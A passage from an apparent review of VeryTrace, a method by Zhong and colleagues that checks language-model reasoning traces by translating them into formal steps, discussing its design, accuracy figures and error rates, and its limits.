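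Zhong and colleagues have the first stage read only the question because a translator that sees the reasoning might leave out a constraint that the reasoning violates. This protects the list of facts and constraints, but the bias can still affect the individual steps because the translator has to read the reasoning to write them. Compared with translating everything at once, splitting the work this way improved accuracy by one problem on AIME and by about 6 percentage points on small planning problems, but lowered it slightly on problems about family relationships.

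Zhong and colleagues examined how much mistranslation mattered by having a language model rate the translations from 1 to 10 in 400 planning trials. The average rating was 7.72 when VeryTrace's verdict on the reasoning was right and 7.55 when it was wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that better translations lead to better verdicts, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence. Either mistranslation causes few of the wrong verdicts, or the rater missed the same errors as the translator.

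In a separate test on solutions to grade-school problems, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. So a person would still have to check its rejections, and couldn't treat its acceptance as proof that a solution is sound.

VeryTrace also avoids the hardest part of checking a raw trace, where a translator would first have to decide which claims the model had withdrawn. Zhong and colleagues told the models to number their steps, make each one as small as possible, and list its premises, so the text is closer to a written solution than to R1's wandering reasoning. Traces with more steps also take more work to check, and Zhong and colleagues warn that very long ones could take a lot.
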